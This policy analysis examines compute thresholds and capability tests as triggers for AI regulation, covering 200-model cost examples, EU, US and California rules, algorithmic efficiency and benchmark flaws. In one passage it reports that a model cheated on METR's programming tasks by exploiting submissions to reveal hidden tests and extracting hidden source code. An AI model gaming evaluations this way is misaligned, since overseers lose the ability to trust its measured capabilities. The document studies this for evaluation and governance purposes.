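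These three works agree, but Heim and Koessler each co-wrote two of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus among researchers. Some support compute thresholds if governments design them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside closer proxies. They may disagree partly because they have different actions in mind for a threshold to set off.

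### An example with 200 models

Suppose developers train 200 models in a year, and 4 of them are dangerous. A compute filter flags 20 models, including 3 of the dangerous ones. If flagged developers have to file a report, the regulator receives 17 needless reports and misses 1 dangerous model. If they have to stop training, the developers of 17 safe models stop needlessly, and training continues on 1 dangerous model.

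With invented but plausible costs of $100,000 for a needless report and $100 million for a needless halt, the false alarms cost $1.7 million under the reporting duty and $1.7 billion under the halt. Whether the halt is still worth it depends on how much harm it prevents. Let p be the probability that a flagged model is dangerous, F the cost of halting a harmless model, and B the net benefit of halting a dangerous one. On average, halting flagged models is worthwhile if

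p × B > (1 − p) × F

Here p is 15%, so B must be more than about $570 million. A government that fears a pandemic could easily put B far higher, so a crude measure doesn't always rule out a drastic action. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear regulators go further and give large accidents more weight than their death tolls alone would imply. They accept a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100.

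But even a government that would accept 17 needless halts can avoid most of them by ordering tests first. Suppose a test costs $1 million per model, identifies all 3 dangerous models among the 20 and wrongly fails 2 of the 17 harmless ones. The regulator then halts 5 models instead of 20. The tests cost $20 million in total and prevent 15 needless halts, which would have cost $1.5 billion.

The regulator could instead drop the filter and test all 200 models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* objects that this would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk. In the example, the extra 180 tests would cost $180 million and catch the fourth dangerous model, which may well be worth the money. But the cost would fall largely on small developers, and if the test wrongly failed even 2% of the extra harmless models, it would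 cause three or four more needless halts. The case for a filter is strongest when tests are expensive or often wrong.

To further reduce false alarms, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly. This would help most with models over the threshold for an obviously harmless reason. But it would also give developers an official to lobby, and a hurried regulator may exempt a dangerous model.

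### Heavier burdens make the measure worse

So far the example assumes that developers behave the same way whatever the threshold sets off. Few would redesign a training run to avoid a $100,000 report, but many would consider it to avoid a $100 million halt. Suppose the developers of two of the three flagged dangerous models find more efficient training methods that bring those models below the threshold without making them less capable.

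| | Reporting duty | Halt, nobody avoids it | Halt, two developers avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models flagged | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Dangerous models caught | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Cost of false alarms | $1.7 million | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

Under the reporting duty, a flagged model was 27 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one, but after the two developers respond to the halt, it is only about 3.4 times as likely. To be worthwhile, the halt now has to prevent $1.7 billion of harm per dangerous model, three times as much as before. A regulator could have correctly concluded from the reports that the filter caught three-quarters of dangerous models, but that figure would be far off under the halt. This is Goodhart's law in its original form, since the regularity held only until the regulator relied on it for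 control.

Pressure on a proxy grows with the burden attached to it. The example illustrates this principle but can't show how strong the effect is, because the number of developers who avoid the halt is an assumption. Some developers of harmless models would avoid it too, which would reduce false alarms without catching any additional dangerous models. If developers could get below the threshold only by building weaker models, avoidance would make those models safer, and the threshold would partly serve its purpose.

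Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* predicts that developers will keep their compute use down to escape additional scrutiny. It notes that start-ups, universities and most Chinese companies already have reasons to use compute efficiently. Their discoveries make it easier for everyone else to stay below a threshold, so even a modest regulatory burden may eventually encourage developers to do so.

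If a report leads to a test and a failed test leads to a halt, a developer deciding how much compute to use will also consider the cost of the whole sequence. In the example, 5 of the 20 flagged models end in a halt, so a developer that can't yet tell how its model will perform faces an expected cost of about $26 million. That is roughly a quarter of the cost of an automatic halt, so the developer has correspondingly less reason to stay below the threshold. But a developer that expects its model to fail the test faces slightly more than the full $100 million. Putting a test before the halt therefore mostly helps developers of harmless models, and those that expect to fail still have as much reason to stay below the threshold.

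### Whether a light trigger achieves anything

A reporting requirement doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous model. *The California Report* describes critics' warnings of "transparency washing", in which companies disclose information and nothing else changes. It argues that disclosure is more likely to lead to change if the information is public, so that journalists, researchers and campaigners can use it, and if the government has a plan for acting on it.

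Reporting duties may also change what companies do before they report. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers of the largest models to report their security measures and the results of their safety tests. According to Heim and Koessler, the order did not require developers to adopt such measures or run tests, but a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible to the regulator. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

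A duty to report incidents can help with dangerous models that the threshold missed, if it also covers developers below the threshold. *The California Report* argues that such reports can reveal harms that regulators did not think to look for. It also cites evidence that many people fail to report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and says reporting will probably work best when the reporter and the regulator both want to solve the problem. Reading the reports also costs money. One estimate for mandatory reports of cyber incidents in the United States runs to billions of dollars over ten years.

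In the 200-model example, the reporting duty gives the regulator 20 files, 3 of them about dangerous models, but the files alone prevent no harm. The regulator also needs the staff to read them, the power to order tests, and the authority to require safeguards or a halt when a model fails. The critics are therefore right that a reporting duty is ineffective without follow-up, but that doesn't justify automatically halting every model the compute filter catches. The hardest case is a model that could do serious harm during training, before anyone has tested it properly. Reporting and then testing may be too slow for such a model, so the government has to choose between many needless halts and the risk of acting too late.

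## Using training compute as the measure

The European Union, the United States and California have all used training compute to pick out AI models for closer attention. Their thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and they don't all count the same operations. Developers can also now get far more capability from each operation than they could when officials set the first thresholds.

### Why regulators chose compute

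A developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins. For a language model, engineers use the approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta had to plan both numbers before training, so it could have told a regulator months ahead that the model would exceed the European line.

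An inspector can check the formula's estimate against the hardware used. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model took about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At their rated 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 35% of the rated speed, which is normal for a large run. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth as much compute, that would have implied the chips ran at 3.5% of their rated speed, and an inspector would have asked why. The inspector would still need to establish which chip-hours went into which model.

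Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, made much the same case for compute in a 2025 article written with staff of Google DeepMind. Before training a model, developers decide roughly how much compute to use. Auditors can examine the amount afterwards, and regulators can compare it across companies.

Training compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold helps to spare small developers. An H100 chip running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed needs about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, and 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Transformer argues that a compute threshold therefore places the burden of testing on companies that can afford it. It also argues that alternatives, such as the number of users or the money spent on a model, are less closely related to performance. Regulators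 can measure some of these only after release, which may be too late to prevent harm.

### What each rule counts

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its main compute threshold at 10^26 operations, with a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, reused the 10^26 threshold and added a revenue test.

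| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Test of company size | Operations the text mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before release |
| Biden order (revoked) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | None | Training, with no list of activities |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the heavier duties | The original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |

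SB 53 requires any developer above the compute threshold to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only developers that also exceed the revenue limit must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a stricter rule at the same threshold. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would require developers to submit any model above 10^26 operations to government testing before release.

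Whether a rule applies can depend on which computation is counted. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Synthetic data is training material that another model has written. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 0.8 × 10^25 for post-training and 2 × 10^25 for generating synthetic data. The total is 8.8 × 10^25 without the synthetic data, which is below a threshold of 10^26, and 10.8 × 10^25 with it, which is above. Epoch AI reads the European rule as including synthetic data and the Biden order as leaving it out. Its own widely used estimates of training compute also leave it out, so researchers can't compare them directly with the European threshold.

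Fine-tuning raises a separate difficulty because thousands of companies adapt models that somebody else trained. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Unlike the American chip controls, none of these rules adjusts for how many bits each number uses. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can train faster and more cheaply, but its operation count stays the same.

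### How better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

Suppose a regulator draws a line at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have a dangerous ability. If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer can produce the same ability with

10^26 / g^t

The compute required falls to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years at a threefold yearly gain, or to 4.6 × 10^23 at a sixfold yearly gain. Both figures are below the European and American thresholds.

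Estimates of g vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months, a 1.68-fold yearly gain. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving every 8 months, or a nearly threefold yearly gain. Its 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that g had reached about 4.

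| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. It was one of the few models that people believed to be above 10^25 when European legislators chose that figure as their threshold. DeepSeek's V3 beat the original GPT-4 on common tests 21 months later with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth as much. The compute needed to match GPT-4's performance therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and probably by more, since V3 was the better model. V3 is below the European threshold by the formula. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's compute, so it depends on an outside estimate.

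*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the historical gain came from changes that help more as compute grows, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models have therefore improved more slowly than average, which the smooth curve in the table hides. Dividing 10^26 by 216 may exaggerate how capable a model trained with 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP would be. The estimates by Ho and colleagues also cover only how well models predict text during pre-training, so they don't measure dangerous abilities or include improvements in post-training.

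More efficient training lets capable models stay below a fixed compute threshold, but growing budgets also bring more models above it. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. A regulator concerned about one particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, would need to lower the threshold as methods improve, while one that wants to examine only the newest abilities would need to raise it. Transformer favours raising the threshold slowly to track newly emerging abilities, and leaves open what to do once those abilities spread to smaller models.

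In theory, a law could set its threshold in effective compute, which accounts for algorithmic efficiency. But the regulator would then have to know each developer's algorithmic efficiency. It could learn that only by measuring how capable the developer's models are for the compute used to train them, and once it had measured capability, it would have little need for the compute figure.

### Capability that the count underrates or leaves out

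A regulator could account for better pre-training algorithms by revising the compute threshold every year or two. Epoch AI thinks this would probably not be enough, because developers have also changed what they spend compute on. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute.

Reasoning training is the most important change. In this form of post-training, a model practises on problems and learns to work through them at length before answering. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 at its high setting. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference.

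OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, so both the comparison and the compute figure are informed guesses. The o1 model also uses more compute on each answer, so training alone doesn't account for the whole improvement. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case because the developer published results from the same model during training. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, according to Epoch AI.

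A regulator adding up the operations would see an increase of only 10% or 20%, even though the model was very different. The mismatch may be largest while a technique is new and uses little compute. Compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months in 2025, and as it approaches the amount used for pre-training, it will noticeably raise any total that includes post-training. The total may still be a poor measure of capability, because an operation can add much more capability in one stage than in the other.

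*Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it came out later and was more capable. At the time, OpenAI could improve its models faster by expanding post-training on a smaller model than by repeating GPT-4.5's huge pre-training run. Before either model came out, Transformer had suggested placing a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to use. The suggestion assumed that each generation would need much more compute than the last.

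Distillation also weakens the link between a model's own training compute and its ability. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. If that ratio held for today's largest models, which nobody has shown, a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could produce a student with only 6 × 10^24. The teacher would exceed every threshold in the table, but the student would fall below the main ones.

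How much this matters depends on who owns the teacher. If the same company trains both models, the regulator already knows about the company and can ask about the student. But if another company trains the student, perhaps on outputs it has bought or taken, that company may never have crossed a compute threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

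Synthetic data can transfer ability in a similar way when a stronger model writes it. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, which it calls an unusually high share. A rule can count that compute, as the European one does, but developers keep inventing related uses of models that are harder to classify. For the Chinese model Kimi K2, models wrote whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Other developers use models to grade, filter and rewrite human data.

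Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also take substantial compute to train and run. Epoch AI says current rules do not capture this compute. The preamble to the EU's AI Act is arguably broad enough to include it, though, since it refers to any activity meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. If a company used one reward model to train five products, an official would still have to decide how to divide the reward model's compute among them.

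A measure of training compute can't include what happens after release. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to a programmer's files and tools, which makes it a much better coding assistant without further training. OpenAI's o3 also scores considerably higher with tools than without. Transformer suggests that rules could also consider inference compute, the operations a model performs while answering. But users choose how long the model works on each task, so the developer can't give a single figure for inference compute before training.

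### Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have had to estimate how far efficiency has shifted the frontier. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models released that year below 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some were well below that figure. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI systems to speed up the search for more of them.

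If he is right, the 10^26 figure in the Biden order and SB 53 no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. SB 53 requires a report with each new model above that figure, so a company could release a leading model without having to report on it. McCandlish also said that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face fell outside regulation because of the 10^26 line.

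McCandlish gave no total for any model and no accounting method. The method matters because a company could truthfully place the same model on either side of the line, as in the earlier example, where one count gave 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP and another gave 10.8 × 10^25. The word "most" in the statement also allows for one or more models above the line, perhaps including a teacher model used to train the others.

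Anthropic has an interest in the claim too, because it was campaigning for a lower threshold and the statement presents the company as unusually efficient. But McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors, and he expected a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The claim also fits an earlier report by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. He reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

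None of this is independent evidence. An auditor with access to chip records could settle the matter by recalculating the totals using a common definition.

### The dispute over a line at 10^25

Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in California as a starting point, but in June 2026 it proposed a lower federal threshold (Anthropic, 2026). The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also accepts that a capability threshold may become necessary if dangerous models come to need less compute.

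The company has since turned the proposal into a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of very serious harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. Compute would thus help determine which developers have to test and report, but blocking a model would require a separate finding about its risk.

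On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also cover much weaker ones. Large laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small firms and independent developers. Fortune's *David Sacks Says Anthropic's Dario Amodei Wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

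Sacks would have a good case against a line at 10^25 alone. A well-funded start-up can afford a run costing about $14 million, and efficiency gains mean that some models above the line will be well behind the frontier. But the June proposal has other conditions, which would exempt a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget however much compute it used. The companies that could reasonably complain are large ones that train mid-sized models and firms growing towards the revenue limit. Smaller developers might also worry that Congress would keep the compute line and drop the exemptions.

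The exemptions reduce safety. At $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, a developer with a research budget of $300 million could train a model as large as Anthropic's recent ones without having to meet any of the proposal's requirements.

Sacks and McCandlish also describe the frontier very differently. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the leading models by a wide margin if they all use 10^27, but it is already too high if several use less than 10^26. Both descriptions could be accurate for different companies. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025, while Anthropic says it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though McCandlish admits that Anthropic can't see their data. If both descriptions are accurate, a single threshold would treat similarly capable models differently because their developers use different methods.

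### Drift without evidence of gaming

There is no public evidence that any developer has sized a model to stay under a compute threshold. Models have become more capable for a given amount of compute, and some leading ones were reportedly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but this doesn't show that legal thresholds influenced developers' plans. Developers would want efficiency anyway, partly because smaller models cost less to run each time a customer uses them.

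The known cases have ordinary explanations. Epoch attributes GPT-5's smaller training budget to the quick returns from post-training. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet seven months before California had a compute threshold, and it now advocates a rule that would cover more of its own models. The duties attached to the 10^26 threshold have been fairly light so far, mostly publishing and reporting, so developers have had little reason to redesign a training run to avoid them.

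The lack of evidence of gaming is only mildly reassuring, because companies keep the relevant records private. An internal memo comparing training plans above and below a threshold would be much stronger evidence than a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. For now, regulators have grounds to revise outdated thresholds and broaden what counts as training compute, but not to accuse developers of avoiding the thresholds.

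### Whether compute still works as a filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the most detailed case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that governments had adopted specific numbers without good evidence that risk changes at those levels. Researchers can predict how loss falls as compute grows, but they have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear. She also pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones, and to methods that improve a model after pre-training with little extra compute.

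One of her examples is Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so the formula for training compute gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama 3 had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. Both totals are below 10^25 FLOP. The example is good evidence that compute ranks models imperfectly, but no threshold in force would have treated the two models differently.

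Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, shares Hooker's doubts and adds that scrutiny above a compute threshold encourages developers to use less compute to stay below it. He and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have since argued for regulating the largest AI companies instead of individual models.

Heim and Koessler accept much of Hooker's account of training compute, so they want to use it only as a first filter. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how many dangerous models a filter would miss and whether another filter would do better. Defenders of the measure expect new dangers to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a reason. A better algorithm lets a small developer reach an old capability with less compute, but it also lets a large developer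 reach a new one first. Seeing a dangerous ability in the largest models then gives society time to prepare before it spreads.

That argument depends on good algorithms spreading quickly. If one company keeps its methods secret, it can reach a new capability with less compute than its rivals have already used. McCandlish's statement suggests that something like this may have happened in 2026, so it challenges the defenders more seriously than Hooker's older examples do. It doesn't show that small developers can do the same, because Anthropic also has a great deal of compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and the count for a single model excludes those experiments.

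Transformer recommends a wider definition that could include models below the compute threshold. It notes that versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Such a clause would cover a distilled student model or an unusually efficient one. But a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law's testing requirement applied, and the regulator would lose the certainty that made compute attractive as a measure.

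A threshold of 10^26 FLOP now appears to miss some of the models that most need attention. Lowering it to 10^25 and exempting small companies would cover more of them at a modest cost, provided that crossing the threshold only triggers reporting and testing. However, if training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^25 in two years and fall below the lower threshold too.

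## Using capability tests as the measure

A capability test measures what a model can do, so a regulator doesn't have to guess its abilities from the size of its training run. For example, to find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, testers can let specialists use it and count the mistakes in their plans. But the score is still a proxy for danger. It depends on the attack the testers had in mind, the task they chose to represent it, and how they ran and scored the task.

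### From a biological attack to a number

Anthropic has published enough about one of its thresholds to trace it from the feared harm to the final number. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models, a model reaches the CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

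Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 against this threshold before releasing it in February 2026, and described the results in the model's system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. In one trial, PhD-level experts worked out step-by-step protocols for reconstructing a virus that is hard to make, one group with the model's help and a control group without it. Graders used a rubric by the consultancy Deloitte to count the critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18. If the assisted group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, Anthropic could not use the trial to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

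| Step | Anthropic's choice | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A state programme develops a biological weapon | Biology is the most serious route to mass harm |
| Capability | Substantial help with expert work | Such programmes lack knowledge more than laboratory skill |
| Task | Experts write a protocol for one difficult virus | A good written plan predicts success in the laboratory |
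| Score | Average critical failures, out of 18 | The average protocol matters more than the best one |
| Cut-off | Fewer than 1.8 | A model that leaves more failures than this gives too little help |

Anthropic acknowledges that the early steps are uncertain. It has a limited understanding of the likely attackers and of how a model's abilities would translate into real risk, partly because it can't see restricted information. The experts it surveyed generally agree that tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, matters in laboratory work, but some think it is less of a barrier than people suppose. If those experts are right, a good written protocol is more dangerous than was assumed in the trial. Using an average is also debatable, because a weapons programme needs only one protocol that works.

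The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, so Anthropic counted the trial as evidence that the model was below CBRN-4. The cut-off was 4.5 in earlier rounds, but Anthropic lowered it to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought this better represented the difficulty of turning a complex protocol into physical work. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, but a later model that averaged 3 failures would fall below the old cut-off and not the new one.

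A simple calculation shows how much the two cut-offs differ. Suppose a protocol has 18 critical steps and each fails independently with probability q. The chance that a protocol has no critical failure is then

(1 − q)^18

The old cut-off corresponds to q = 25%, which gives a flawless protocol about 0.6% of the time. The new one corresponds to q = 10%, which gives one about 15% of the time, or 27 times as often. The result for Opus 4.6 implies q = 37% and roughly one flawless protocol in 3,700. Success is more likely than the formula suggests, because failures aren't independent (a strong expert will make fewer of them throughout) and a real team could correct some mistakes in the laboratory.

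The results also depend on how long the experts had. Those using Claude Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 critical failures, those using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and those using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on some of Anthropic's other biology tests and worse on others, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between them on this test came from the Opus 4.6 group having one day less. Anthropic acknowledges that the different conditions may explain some of it.

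### How cheating changed a result

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. It uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. From the results it estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time.

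In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks it exploited its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table shows what a regulator would have concluded with a trigger of 40 hours, about one working week.

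| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Trigger at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not reached |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Reached |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Reached |

The best way to score cheating depends on which danger the regulator fears. If it fears that AI will take over research, a task completed by cheating is poor evidence either way, because the model might or might not have been able to do the work honestly. If it fears hacking, a model that breaks into hidden files has shown part of that ability, and counting the attempt as a failure, as METR usually does, hides this. Oddly for a safety measure, METR's rule also makes a model look less capable the more it cheats.

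METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. It based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion may well be right, but it relied on expert judgement and partly on data from the company whose model was being tested.

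### How software around the model changed a result

A model's score on a capability test can depend heavily on its harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its chosen actions and stores its notes. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. If a rule had set a trigger at 80%, Astra would have crossed it only with the second harness.

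ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses a Standard harness that treats every company's model alike. The model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories to fit in its memory. These features affected the score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

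The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, since every model plays under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter's result is probably more informative for a safety trigger, because a user with harmful aims would have access to features like these. But a regulator could easily confuse the two. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness.

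ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for a dangerous ability, but Anthropic found a similar effect in a test it used to judge a safety threshold. The test measured how well Opus 4.6 could do AI research tasks, and an experimental harness more than doubled the model's performance with the standard one. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the best result at a 427-fold speed-up and says Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Because the experimental harness more than doubled performance, the speed-up with the standard harness must have been less than about 214-fold. The model would therefore have passed a 300-fold cut-off only with the experimental harness.

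### Flawed questions

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes a set of hidden checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. One problem's checks required a function name that its description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used any other name.

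That makes about 82 bad problems and leaves 418 that the audit did not fault. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, or roughly 404 problems. It therefore solved between 77% of the 418, if it somehow solved every bad problem, and about 97%, if it failed every bad one. Someone applying a trigger at 90% could not tell from the published score whether the model belonged above or below it.

A model can solve a nearly impossible problem if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such problems. In at least one case, the model's reasoning included details it had learned from the software's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. Leaked answers therefore made models look more capable than they were, while the flawed checks had the opposite effect.

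OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the test's 731 tasks broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. Some tasks rejected correct code, and others accepted incomplete code. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. By the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, and its success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. A regulator would again be unable to tell whether the model had crossed a trigger at 85%.

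*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the whole test, estimates that models can't fairly solve 15% to 24% of the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI uses results from such programming tests in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework. If two of the most widely used tests in the field had this many errors, secret tests of dangerous abilities, which fewer people can check, may also have undiscovered errors.

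### When a model passes every test

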